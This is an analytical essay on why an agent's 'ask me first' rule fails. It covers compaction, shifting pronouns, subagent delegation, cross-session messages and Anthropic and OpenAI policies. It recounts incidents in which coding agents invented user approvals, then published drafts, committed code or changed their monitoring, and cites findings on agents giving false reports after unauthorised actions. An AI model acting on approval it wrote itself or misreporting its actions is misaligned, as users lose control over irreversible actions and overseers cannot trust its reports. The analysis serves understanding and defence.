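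The effect of compaction also depends on how the rule reaches the agent. In another test, with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, because the harness didn't compact that message. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the user typed the rule into the conversation, as Ana did, by 45 when the rule was a stored memory, and by 33 when it was the output of a tool.

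Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A requirement to get approval before deleting newsletters belongs in the first group, because nothing in a model's training makes it reluctant to delete them.

These figures are for a single compaction, and a session as long as Ana's may go through several. Over four rounds, violations rose from 0% to 78%. As Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

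### When the summary keeps the rule but loses Ana

The retention figures may overstate how often an approval requirement survives, because a summary can keep a ban but change who can lift it. Wang and colleagues told their judge to count a rule as present "even if paraphrased or shortened", and didn't mention who has to approve. A human annotator who checked 50 summaries agreed with the judge on all of them, but was answering the same question.

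Only one of the 15 inserted rules requires approval. It tells the agent to show the user what it is about to do and "wait for my go-ahead". The test checks whether the agent waits, but nobody other than the user offers a go-ahead, so an agent that was wrong about who must approve would still pass. The paper's appendices give no example of a summary that kept a rule but changed the approver. Chen also sorts summaries by whether they kept or dropped the rule, and most of the rules in Chen are bans that don't involve an approver.

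The invented lines below show what such measurements could miss. Each is something a summarizer might write about Ana's rule.

| Line in the summary | Who can lift the ban, taken literally | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wrote: "Do not delete any email until I tell you to." | Ana | Nothing |
| The agent must not delete any email until Ana tells it to. | Ana | Only the pronouns |
| The user wants no deletions until they confirm. | Whoever is the user at the time | A role has replaced Ana. |
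| No deletions without approval. | Anyone | The approver is missing. |
| Do not delete any email until I tell you to. | The author of the summary, which is the agent | The words are Ana's, but the speaker is not. |
| Ana asked me to confirm before deleting. | Ana, or perhaps the agent | "Confirm" may now mean that the agent checks its own work. |
| Next step: delete the 212 newsletters once confirmed. | Not stated | The ban has become a step in the plan. |

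A judge that asks only whether the rule is still there would probably accept the first five lines, and perhaps the sixth.

OpenClaw's prompt encourages lines like the third because it refers to what "the user" is trying to accomplish. The change does no harm while Ana is the only user. But her sentence didn't specify whether Ben could give permission after taking over at five, and under the third line he can. The summarizer introduced that answer by following a template, without anyone having chosen it.

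The fourth line is more dangerous because it leaves out the approver. This is easy to do in English, and summaries tend to leave things out. If the bank's email then contains the word "approved", an agent that accepts this as approval has not misread "I", because "I" is no longer in the rule. If this line is all that remains of Ana's rule, a later summary cannot restore her name.

Whether the fifth line causes trouble depends on what surrounds it. Under a heading such as "Instructions from the user", most readers would probably take "I" to mean Ana. Without such a heading, "I" would ordinarily mean whoever wrote the summary, so the decision would be theirs. The summarization prompts also differ. Anthropic's describes the summarizer, addressed as "you", as having written the transcript and as continuing the work afterward. The agent is therefore writing a note to itself, and "I" in such a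 note would normally mean the agent. According to OpenClaw's prompt, another model will continue the work, which at least gives the summarizer a reason to spell out who is who.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closest to naming this problem. It distinguishes three ways a rule can fail when software assembles the model's input. In eviction, the rule disappears. In aliasing, it survives in a weaker or altered form that no longer allows and forbids the same things. In binding instability, which one table calls "reference drift", the rule's text is still visible but applies to the wrong "actor, object, or condition".

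A changed approver would fit that definition, since it mentions actors. But the rules Santos-Grueiro shows are "Do not use external tools", "Never delete data" and "Proceed only if condition Z is true". None of them involves a person, and the paper gives results for binding instability as a whole, not for changed actors. Binding instability was also the weakest and noisiest of the three effects. The term describes a change in the text that reaches the model, whereas an agent's reading of "I" can drift while the text stays the same.

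The findings on aliasing are more informative. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro checked whether each rule still allowed and forbade the same actions after compaction. Without protective measures, at most 4.5% of the rules did with Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and at most 18.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the rules that remained in the summary had become weaker. The conditions were extreme, with small models and only 260 tokens for the whole input, so Ana should not expect rates like these. But the results show that a rule's meaning can easily change even when the rule remains in the summary.

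None of these studies separates reference drift from deletion, and no other published study appears to. The comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Chen show that agents do much worse without the rule than with it, which makes deletion the best-supported explanation for failures after compaction. They do not show how often agents take a surviving rule to refer to the wrong person.

Chen's test with GLM could be extended to find out. More versions of the summary could keep the rule but replace Ana with "the user", leave out the approver, or copy her pronouns without her name. Someone other than Ana would then say "go ahead". If agents accepted that person's permission only with the altered summaries, the error would come from the summarizer. If they also accepted it when the summary quoted Ana by name, the cause would have to be how the agent read the rule or the permission.

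## When have agents taken their own words for the user's?

Ana's rule could survive every compaction word for word and still fail if the agent wrote her permission itself. In the first half of 2026, a number of people reported agents that wrote something a user might type, then carried on as if the user had typed it. These reports show agents producing the kind of message that would lift an approval requirement, but none mentions a standing instruction like Ana's, so they don't show such a requirement failing.

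In each case, the agent does up to three things: it writes a message that sounds like the user, takes the message to be the user's, and acts on it. A transcript shows what the agent wrote and did, but not whether it took the message to be the user's. To judge that, people have relied on the agent's next action or its answers to questions, and neither is very good evidence.

### "Please deploy"

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two incidents from late January 2026. In one, he asked Claude Code to run a local preview of an article he was writing and tell him the five worst typos or errors. It found five bad ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected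 the typos and published the article again.

The agent wrote the message, acted on it and later credited it to Dwyer. But its answer shows only whose message it thought this was when he asked. It may have treated the message differently when it published the draft. Agents' accounts of their own unauthorised actions can be unreliable. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined 1,081 cases in which open-weight agents broke a rule after reading the fact that made the action forbidden. When a request for permission followed the action, 70% of the agents' reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise.

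Dwyer doesn't mention telling the agent to wait for his approval before publishing. He had been running Claude Code and other agents with permission prompts switched off since about June 2025, so the harness probably wouldn't have prompted him for approval. Still, he had asked only for a preview and a list of errors, and publishing went well beyond that request.

In the other incident, Claude Code had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked Dwyer whether to search again for the missing routes, then replied to itself, "That's enough, thanks!" In the same reply, it picked out the best fare and continued, "I'll check Skyscanner manually for the Paris route". The only harm was that the search stopped early.

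The agent wrote both the question "Want me to re-run" and the line after it, where "I" refers to Dwyer, as it would if he had typed it, because the agent was not going to check Skyscanner by hand. "Me" in the question refers to the agent. Each pronoun is correct for its voice, so this looks like misattribution rather than reference drift, and putting Ana's name into her rule wouldn't help prevent it.

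### Answering its own question

Dwyer returned to the subject in April in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). He relays a Reddit thread in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a machine with an expensive Nvidia processor, and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. He also adds a case from a reader called nathell, whose agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" (meaning record the changes in the project's history). Dwyer says the agent treated its own question as approval. According to nathell, several background commands finished after the question, and the agent then wrote a cheerful go-ahead in nathell's name.

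In *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*, Janus describes what is almost certainly the same project, the translation of a language-processing program from Haskell to Clojure. He left Claude Code to work with little supervision beyond "a round of 'Continue's and 'Yes please's". In a session like that, the user answers nearly every question from the agent with a short yes, which a model trained to predict text could easily predict.

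Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem, and a commenter there added a case from the end of March that closely resembles nathell's. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had asked whether to commit its work and update the project's CLAUDE.md file. A notice then appeared that a subagent had completed an experiment, followed by a line that began "Yes, please commit" and specified what CLAUDE.md should contain. The agent had started reading a file when the user interrupted and wrote, "I didn't type that". Claude replied that the message had "appeared as if it came from you" and that it would disregard it.

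Dwyer's agent insisted that the user had written the message, while this one conceded immediately. But the commenter had just told it the right answer, so its reply is weak evidence of what it had assumed before. The transcript is more informative because Claude Code marks typed input and the agent's output with different symbols. The invented "Yes" has the agent's symbol, so the harness attributed it correctly, at least on the screen.

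Nwaneri's *Who Said What to Whom* recounts another unwanted commit, which a developer reported on X on 20 February. The developer had sent Claude Code an error message, and it responded, "Commit these changes?" He asked, "What changes?" and it started committing. Nwaneri concludes that it had read its own question as the developer's instruction. That is possible, but the agent did not invent a message in this case, and it may instead have taken "What changes?" for a yes.

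When the developer stopped the agent, the harness showed a permission prompt. He refused, and the agent kept asking. It later told him that it had confused the order of turns because subagents were updating the conversation history at different times. Nwaneri accepts this explanation, citing a report in a GitHub issue that several subagents share one session ID. A shared ID would make it hard to trace which agent did what, but it doesn't show how the model read a two-word question.

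### Messages in loops, and in another harness

Young is a co-founder of Geodesic Research and used to test models for misuse at the UK's AI Security Institute. He and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the training, which it followed. Young gives two examples, one from Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7. He doesn't mention a rule requiring approval, and such loops are meant to run without anyone approving each step.

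RYSH233 (2026), in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, reports the same problem in Cursor, a coding tool like Claude Code, during a session with Opus 4.7 on 27 May. The agent had offered a choice of next steps labelled A, B and C. A message reading "I choose B" in Chinese then appeared, and the agent responded as if the user had sent it. It was labelled "Human:" and had a date and time, along with the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. Other messages that the user hadn't sent contained instructions to stop, or to continue because the agent's last response "was interrupted".

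Cursor's staff confirmed two separate faults that presented messages as the user's when the user hadn't written them. In one, Cursor added a message saying the response had been interrupted, even when it was complete, and the model continued. In the other, the model wrote out the labels and tags that mark a user's message. Cursor didn't escape these tags (convert them to a form that software treats as plain text), so the model's output could look like a real message. RYSH233 also saw several costly requests within a few minutes, because the agent did paid work in response to messages nobody had sent. The staff later wrote that newer versions had made the false interruptions less common, but they were still tracking the fake "Human:" messages.

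In *Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent*, MikePendo describes a similar problem in a mid-April version of Cursor. The agent sometimes replied to a blank message that the user hadn't sent. At other times it claimed the user had told it to carry out a plan, and made changes the user had to undo. This happened with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Composer 2.

The table leaves out the Reddit case, about which Dwyer gives few details.

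| Case | What the agent apparently took to be the user's | What it did | Was it supposed to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwyer's draft | "Please deploy" | Published the draft | No rule reported, and prompts usually off |
| Dwyer's flights | "That's enough, thanks!" | Stopped searching | It had asked a question. |
| nathell's translation | A go-ahead to commit | Treated it as approval | It had asked a question. |
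| The LessWrong commenter | "Yes, please commit" | Read a file before the user stopped it | It had asked a question. |
| The developer on X | Possibly its own question | Started to commit | It had asked, and the harness also showed a prompt. |
| Young's loop | Messages labelled "Human:" | Changed its monitoring | No rule reported |
| RYSH233's session | "I choose B" | Responded to the choice | It had offered options. |
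| MikePendo's chats | Blank messages and instructions | Made unwanted changes | No rule reported |

In five of these eight cases, the agent had just asked the user something. An agent that asks "Shall I commit this?" should wait for the answer, so until the user replies it is in the same position as an agent under Ana's rule, even though a question isn't a standing instruction. Her rule would also make the agent ask such questions often, so it may give the agent more chances to invent a "yes", even though it requires a real one before each deletion.

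### Where the extra message comes from

Dwyer first thought that the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why the model was so confident that he had written them. But the invented messages don't sound much like reasoning. A model's reasoning usually goes over the task and the latest results, whereas the flight message contains thanks and an instruction to stop. The symbols in the LessWrong transcript also count against a labelling error. Dwyer later noted that several readers doubted his explanation, because people had seen similar things with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website.

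The harness may still contribute by running the model before the user has answered. It normally waits for the user after the model replies, but finished background work can also trigger a turn. Suppose the agent asks Ana, "I found 212 newsletters. Shall I delete them?" while she is at lunch and a subagent is still checking the invoices. When the subagent finishes, the harness adds a notice to the record and runs the model again. The notice may carry the user tag, but it doesn't answer the question. The model has to write something, and the most natural continuation is Ana's reply.

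Both nathell and the LessWrong commenter describe this sequence. Young's loop resembles it, since the agent keeps working with nobody typing. Dwyer's draft fits less well because he mentions no notice between the list of typos and "Please deploy", although he did suspect that Claude Code had started using subagents more.

An extra turn explains why the model writes something, but not why it writes as the user. One commenter on Young's post points out that a base model can continue any text, including the user's side of a conversation. Chat models normally write only their own side, because role tags separate the two and the models are trained to stay within theirs. The commenter suspects that the tags failed and Claude continued as if it were writing the user's turn. Coding agents also have to write in a user's voice when they instruct subagents.

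The "I choose B" message supports this explanation. Its label, date and tags are what a model would produce if it were predicting the next entry in a record full of real user messages. Once the message is in the record, its wording probably leads the model to treat it as the user's, since Ye and colleagues found that wording affected how models represent a text's source more than the role tag did.

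Another commenter compares the loops to an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in which a model repeated the word "poem" several hundred times and then switched to other text, mostly nonsense but sometimes passages copied from its training data. A monitoring loop is repetitive too, but the commenter admits the resemblance is slight. The comparison also doesn't fit cases where the agent had just asked a question about new work.

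Dwyer reports that the invented messages seem to come when a conversation is close to the limit of the context window. This is plausible, because models follow instructions much less well in long histories. But MikePendo, who once thought the problem affected only long chats, includes an example that came after a single message. None of these reports gives a token count. Even if the pattern is real, a full context may not be the cause. A long session contains more questions, more notices and more past approvals to imitate than a short one, so it would contain more invented replies even if the risk at each question stayed the same.

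A more worrying suggestion in the LessWrong discussion is that an invented message could let a model do what it was already inclined to do. If a model "hears" the user say that it may skip a test, it no longer has to choose between obeying and cheating. *The Agent Knew* offers some indirect support. In simulated customer service, four older models from Anthropic and OpenAI made 227 changes that broke company policy. Before 26% of these, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes. But those agents invented facts about the case, not anyone's consent. The suggestion also fits the flight search poorly, unless the model was inclined to stop working. And both users who got an invented "yes" to a commit might well have agreed anyway.

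Missing reasoning could make this worse. In an April 2026 account of quality problems in Claude Code, Anthropic describes a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from later requests, so that Claude continued "increasingly without memory" of why it was doing what it did. A model in that state might find "Yes, please commit" in the record with no sign that it had written those words itself. Anthropic connects the bug with reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug can't fully explain the invented messages, because RYSH233's came from a different harness.

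The best-supported account combines two of these explanations: the harness gives the model a turn while a question to the user is still unanswered, and the model supplies the answer the user would probably have given. The only evidence for the first part is that two users describe the same sequence and that Anthropic's later changes to Claude Code are consistent with it.

### What Anthropic changed

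Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an explanation of the invented messages, but two of its release notes deal with closely related faults. Before a fix in June 2026, Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. Anthropic wrote that after the fix they "can no longer approve a pending action" in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions. The harness itself had labeled these messages as the user's, so even a model that read every source tag correctly would have had the wrong information about who sent them.

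The July note for version 2.1.205 is closer to the commit cases. Anthropic writes that notices about background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted ...". Anthropic evidently knew that agents could act on approvals nobody had given, and connected this with the notices.

The note doesn't show that the notices caused the invented approvals. A reminder that nobody has typed anything could help regardless of why the model writes as the user, just as a reminder of the rule helped in the inbox experiment even though compaction had caused the problem by removing the rule. The note also comes with no figures from before and after the change. It covers only background tasks, so it might not have stopped "Please deploy".

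A simple calculation separates what such a fix might do. The expected number of actions that rest on an invented approval is

N × w × a

where N is the number of times the model gets a turn while a question to the user is open, w is the proportion of those turns in which it writes the user's answer, and a is the proportion of those answers that it acts on. Anthropic's wording suggests that the new sentence is meant to lower a. It may also lower w, because a model that has just processed "no human input" has less reason to continue as the user. A harness that held its notices back until the user had replied would lower N instead, at the cost of leaving the agent idle.

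Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own earlier turn than when it appears in a user's message. Asking the same model to check its own go-ahead may therefore not help much.

The reminder also has to appear in the right place in the model's input. Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages can carry it outside the user's turn, but they are not available on some cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock. LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests from a harness to a model provider, found that Claude Code writes such a message about every three turns. For six days in July 2026, one version of LiteLLM's software moved all of these messages to the top of the input. LiteLLM undid the change because it raised costs. A notice that nobody has typed anything is also of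 little use if it appears hundreds of entries before the question it concerns.

At least one version of Claude Code was designed to answer the agent's questions for the user. According to nocode.tech, version 2.1.198 had a timer that submitted the model's own guess if the user was away for too long. If the user had answered only part of a multi-part question, the timer submitted that part with guesses for the rest. The timer didn't apply to permission prompts, but people who had switched those off had no other check left. The harness passed the guess along as the answer, so this could happen without the model inventing a message or mistaking who wrote one.

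Anthropic has since restricted some of the ways software can answer for a person. In November 2026, for example, it changed cloud sessions in its Cowork product so that a hook (a small program that runs after a tool call) can no longer replace the user's answer to a question from the agent.

### How common is it?

These reports are anecdotes. They don't include how many sessions or open questions passed without an invented reply, so N, w and a are all unknown. Several also reached the public as screenshots or short excerpts, which can leave out a notice that arrived just before. These eight or nine cases can't show whether the problem is common or rare.

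Some cases may also go unnoticed. Dwyer saw several in a single day and then none for months. He suspects that they happen every so often but that people notice only "when it gives itself permission to do something bad". An invented "yes" to a commit that the user wanted anyway does no damage and may never come up. If Ana comes back from lunch to find that the agent has deleted 212 newsletters she was about to let it delete, she may not scroll up to check who approved the deletion.

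## Who is "the user" when one agent instructs another?

The agents in those reports wrote as the user by accident. When an agent starts a subagent, the harness is designed to present the agent's words as a user's, because the subagent's model needs a request to work on and only the agent is there to make one.

Suppose Ana's agent still has three thousand newsletters to sort. She tells it, "Get help if you like, but ask me before you delete any."

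### How "ask me first" changes hands

The agent starts a subagent through a tool call and writes the subagent's task as one of the call's arguments. It might write, "Sort the newsletters from 2024 and delete the ones nobody opened. Ask me first." The harness opens a separate record for the subagent and adds this text as a user message, where a person's request would normally go. The subagent then runs its own loop of model calls and tool calls, and its final reply goes back to the first agent as a tool result.

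Ana doesn't appear in the subagent's record. The first agent wrote the task, so "me" refers to the first agent, and the user tag also indicates the first agent. A careful subagent will finish sorting and reply, "These 212 newsletters look safe to delete. May I?" The first agent can say yes without Ana knowing, even though the subagent asked the party it was told to ask and waited for the answer.

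The first agent made the mistake, by copying Ana's pronoun without her name, and the subagent did nothing wrong. Someone who checked only the subagent's record would see a rule, a question and a permission, and would find no error in them.

The first agent could have worded the task differently, but some of the alternatives are no better.

| Wording in the task | Whom the subagent should ask | What happens to Ana's say |
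|---|---|---|
| "Ask me first." | The first agent | She loses it. |
| "Ask the user first." | The first agent, since it sent the user message | She loses it. |
| "Ask Ana first." | Ana | She keeps it, if the subagent can reach her. |
| "Delete nothing. List what you would delete." | Nobody | She keeps it, if the first agent then asks her. |

In the second wording, "the user" changes its referent at the handover, just as "me" does. It refers to Ana in her own session but to the first agent in the subagent's record. The last wording avoids the problem by leaving the decision in the only session where Ana is typing.

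Longer chains make this worse. Since June 2026, subagents in Claude Code have been able to start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). If every agent copies Ana's "ask me first" unchanged, "me" in each task refers to whoever sent that task. The deepest subagent would therefore ask the subagent directly above it, which is four levels below Ana's own agent.

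Even fairly careful agents would often lose Ana's name. If each agent names her correctly 95% of the time, and no agent can restore her name once it is lost, the name survives all five handovers in about 77% (0.95⁵) of chains. The 95% is only an illustration, but there are many handovers in which a name could be lost. In August, Anthropic removed Claude Code's limit of 200 subagents per session.

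### Tasks that "look fully authorized"

Anthropic met the same problem when it built auto mode, in which fixed rules allow most actions and a second model, standing in for the user, decides whether the user authorized the riskier ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a subagent, the first agent's instruction is the user message, so tasks "look fully authorized". To a reviewer with only the subagent's record, the user would appear to have asked for the newsletters to go.

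Claude Code therefore runs a review before the subagent starts, while it is still possible to tell that the agent chose the task and Ana didn't request it. This review can stop the delegation. A second review, after the subagent finishes, checks whether something it read had taken control of it. That review can only attach a warning to the results, which would come too late if the newsletters had already gone, but the reviewing model also checks the subagent's riskier actions while it works. Anthropic has since closed what its changelog describes as "a gap where a subagent could request a blocked action without review".

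Ana can also step in herself, because Claude Code lets a person open a running subagent and type to it. Until April 2026, messages typed there were missing from the subagent's transcript and, in Anthropic's words, "misattributed to the parent AI". If Ana had typed "Stop, keep those", her order would have been recorded as coming from the first agent.

The one-line note doesn't specify whether the wrong attribution reached the subagent's model or only appeared on the screen. If it did reach the model, the harm would depend on how the model regarded the parent agent. A subagent that treated the parent agent as its user would probably have stopped anyway. One that had learned to distrust approvals and orders from other agents might have given Ana's order too little weight.

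### Messages between sessions

Ana may also have a second session open, where another agent is tidying her calendar. In that session she types, "Tell the email agent it can delete the newsletters." The calendar agent messages the email agent, which has to decide whether the message counts as Ana's permission.

Before 6 June 2026, another Claude session apparently could have counted as "the user". On that date, Anthropic announced that messages relayed from other Claude sessions "no longer carry user authority". The receiving session now refuses relayed permission requests, and auto mode blocks them. Two months later, Anthropic launched messaging between sessions as a separate feature, with a fuller set of rules.

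According to Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, when one session messages another, Claude Code tells the receiving model that the message came from another session and not from the user. The message never counts as consent and can't answer a pending permission prompt. Claude Code also instructs the receiving model never to change permission settings or CLAUDE.md because another session asked. When Claude is the sender, it must not ask another session to do something that its own session has denied or blocked.

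Software enforces only some of this. If the email agent needs a permission it doesn't have, the harness shows Ana the usual prompt, whatever the other agent claims in its message. But if she has already allowed the delete tool in her settings and forbidden deletions only by typing her rule, no prompt appears. Her rule then depends on the model acting on the message's label, and Ye and colleagues' results on wording and role tags give some reason to doubt that it will. Timing is also a problem, because a message that arrives while a session is idle starts a new turn. A session is idle while the agent waits for Ana to answer a question, so the next thing the agent reads may be another agent's message instead of her reply.

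Claude Code also holds a message until the person approves it, but only when exactly one of the two sessions runs without permission prompts. This keeps a supervised agent and an unsupervised one from steering each other unnoticed. Two sessions that both run without prompts can exchange messages freely, although software does the least to enforce a typed rule like Ana's in those sessions.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the inbox incident, has a similar label, which *Session tool* describes. A message between its sessions is marked "isUser=false", and the receiving agent should treat it as data that came through a tool, not as an instruction the end user wrote.

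These rules block true reports along with false ones. Ana did say yes, and the calendar agent did pass it on, but she still has to repeat it in the other window. That seems reasonable, because retyping a sentence takes her a few seconds, while accepting a false report could lose her two hundred emails.

It is still odd that "delete the rest" carries a user's authority when one agent sends it to another as a task, but no authority when sent as a message between sessions. There is a practical reason for the difference. A subagent that gave its task no authority would have nothing to do, whereas a session with a person in it can take instructions from that person instead. But the authority to assign work need not include the authority to lift Ana's ban. A subagent could accept the sorting job from the first agent and still require Ana's permission to delete, provided the task description mentioned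 her.

### Files and notes with no single author

When one agent delegates to another, the instruction containing "me" has one author. Omar's rule file, which Ana copied, also had one author, although he was the wrong person to ask. But many of the texts that agents load have several authors.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack, keeps notes for each channel. Anthropic's *How it works* explains that Claude reads these notes whenever it works in the channel and that anyone there can correct or remove them. Claude can also save notes from public channels for use in every channel of the workspace.

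Suppose one of these notes is "Ask me before deleting anything from the shared drive." Ana said it, Claude wrote it down, and Ben later changed "shared folder" to "shared drive". Kaplan's rule for "I" requires a speaker, and after this editing the note has no clear one. If "me" refers to whoever produced the text, it refers to Claude, or to Claude and Ben together, which makes no sense as an approval rule. If it refers to the person whose wish the note records, it refers to Ana, but nothing in the note identifies her. If it refers to whoever is talking to Claude when the note is loaded, everyone in the workspace can approve their own deletions.

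An agent can't work out the answer from the note alone. One sensible policy is to let shared text add restrictions but not remove them, and Anthropic already follows it for some settings. A project's shared settings file can require a person's approval before messages leave the machine, but it can't turn that requirement off. If notes were treated the same way, an agent that reads "ask me" would still have to stop and ask somebody, and an agent that reads "I've approved deletions here" would not treat that line as permission. The policy doesn't specify whom the agent should ask.

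### Several people, one agent

In a Claude Tag thread, anyone in the channel can redirect work that somebody else started. Anthropic writes that a running session "belongs to everyone there". In its example, Jordan asks Claude for a summary of launch preparations. Sam later replies in the thread, without mentioning Claude, and says to add the vendors' quotes. Claude adds them.

This works well for summaries but is less clear for bans. If Ana writes "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" in a thread and Ben replies "Go ahead", Ben is entitled to steer the session, but Ana's rule still uses the word "I". Anthropic's description covers who can steer, but not whether steering includes lifting a colleague's restriction.

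If Ana writes "go ahead" in the chat program and then deletes the message, Claude isn't notified and keeps the version it read, so she has to write a new reply to withdraw her approval. If she edits the message, Claude receives a note showing the old and new wording. If Ben mentions Claude partway through a long thread that it wasn't following, Claude receives only a window of the messages, which may not include Ana's rule. Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical.

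The same product sometimes ties approval to one person. Since October 2026, when Claude needs a particular person's approval to use a connector, it shows that person a private card with the choices "Allow once" and "Deny", while everyone else sees only that Claude is waiting. By contrast, when Claude posts in another channel, a line under the post names the person it acted for, which in a thread is whoever last addressed Claude. This is close to the current-user reading of "I", since the line would name Ben if he addressed Claude last, even if Ana had asked for the work.

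The difference probably comes from whose account Claude is using. In a channel, Claude normally works through service accounts that an administrator has set up for everybody. A connector to Ana's own account belongs to her, so Ben has no right to approve its use.

Others who build such agents face the same choice. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, written for a rival chat program, distinguishes between who can approve a tool call, whose credentials it runs with, and what other people in the channel see. Korovin, a developer planning an approval system for a chat bot, asked whether only the person who triggered a request may approve it, or anyone with access to the bot. He proposed treating the bot as a shared team tool that doesn't distinguish between users, so anyone could approve any request.

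That proposal is at least easy to state, and a team that knows about it can avoid typing rules with "I" in them. It becomes risky when more people can address the agent than the team realizes. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access*, anyone in a channel where Claude Tag is installed can address it unless an administrator limits access to the organization's own members. Organizations can also let Claude answer in channels they share with other companies, though this is off by default.

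Any policy that names a person also needs a reliable record of who said what. Given the gaps that GroupMemBench found, an agent told that only Ana may approve an action could still mistake Ben's message for hers.

### What the Model Spec settles

The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, sets out five levels of authority for instructions (OpenAI, 2025). From highest to lowest, they are root (fixed rules in the Spec itself), system, developer, user and guideline. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. This order dates from September 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to it in updates through August 2026.

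The Spec clearly addresses two of the threats to Ana's rule. Her bank's email is a tool message, so a request in it can't lift her ban. The agent's own "go ahead" is an assistant message, so it can't either, however much it sounds like her. OpenAI qualified this in October 2025, adding that a model may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. It would be hard to argue that permanently deleting email at the bank's suggestion meets those conditions.

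Ben's case is harder because he and Ana both write user messages, and under the Spec a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts it. When Ben types "Fine, delete the rest of the newsletters" at five o'clock, his instruction therefore replaces her ban. The order of authority has a single level for users, so it doesn't distinguish the person who made a rule from the person who took over from her. A vaguer message from Ben, such as "Keep going", should leave the ban in place, because under the Spec the model should assume that earlier context still applies when that is plausible.

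When Ana's agent writes "Go ahead and delete the rest" in her session, the sentence has no authority. But when the harness passes the same sentence to a subagent as a user message, it outranks everything there except the developer's instructions and OpenAI's own. The Spec describes a message's role as its source, but it also calls the user role a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model" and notes that the application, not the model, sets the role. It adds that a model running in another company's application can't know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. In much the same way, a subagent can't know whether there is a person like Ana separate from the agent instructing it.

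Quoting a user preserves what "I" refers to, but under these rules a quoted sentence has no authority by itself. If the first agent's task includes 'Ana wrote: "Do not delete any email until I tell you to"', a subagent will correctly read "I" as Ana. The task should also tell the subagent, outside the quotation marks, to obey Ana's rule.

OpenAI's September 2025 update added a principle that might help, which is that an agent should act only within a scope that it and the user have agreed on, explicitly or implicitly, like a consultant working under a contract. A consultant who hires a subcontractor can't approve decisions the client has reserved for herself. By that analogy, the first agent can't give a subagent permissions that the first agent never had. But a subagent that takes "the user" to be the first agent may conclude that the first agent's agreement is enough.

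### What Claude's constitution adds

Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, which is about 20,000 words long, directly in training. According to The Decoder, the constitution uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. An interview with Anthropic's head of personality alignment (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) describes the same three as a "principal hierarchy". Anthropic is a specific party, but "operator" and "user" are roles that different people or programs can fill at different times.

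Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that the company trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming, and that the constitution favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification" or declining to go ahead. This is good guidance for Ana's agent at five o'clock, because asking whether Ben may approve is little trouble. It helps a subagent less, because the user it would ask is the first agent, whose authority was in doubt.

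### Where role and person come apart

Both companies rank parties mainly by role, which is sensible for most purposes because a model can't check anyone's identity and an operator serving a million customers can't name each one. But Ana's rule may be about a person rather than a role. The table compares the two approaches for the sentence "Delete the rest", taking "I" in her rule to mean Ana herself.

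| Where the sentence comes from | How it reaches the model | Does it count by role? | Does it count by person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, typing in her session | User message | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, after he takes over | User message | Yes | No |
| The first agent, to a subagent | User message | Yes | No |
| Ana, through her calendar agent | Labelled as coming from another session | No | Yes, if the report is true |
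| Ana, by clicking an option | Tool result, in a harness like Joshi's | No, unless a higher instruction says so | Yes |
| The bank's email | Tool result | No | No |

The two approaches give different results in four of the six rows. Going by role lets somebody else lift Ana's ban in the rows for Ben and the first agent. In the rows for the relayed message and the click, it can lead the model to ignore consent that Ana really gave. A harness can avoid this problem with the click by acting on it directly, before the model reads anything.

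An operator could settle the remaining cases by adding one sentence to the system prompt, "Only Ana can approve deletions", because both OpenAI and Anthropic rank operators above users. The agent would then have to refuse Ben, and a subagent with the same system prompt would have to refuse the first agent. This works only if the model can tell which messages come from Ana, and the "user" tag doesn't identify her.

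## How can an approval requirement be made independent of pronouns?

"Only Ana can approve deletions" has no pronoun, but a model still has to read and apply it. A permission prompt on the delete tool works even if the model has misread something. Other remedies fall between these two in strength, and each stops some of the five failures that could have made Ana lose two hundred emails. The table lists the remedies from weakest to strongest, except that review by a second model comes last because it replaces the person who would answer a prompt.

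| Remedy | Rule lost | Rule ignored | "I" or "you" goes to the wrong party | Message goes to the wrong author | Approval stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name everyone in the rule | No | No | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Restore the rule after compaction | Yes | No | Only if the rule has names | No | No |
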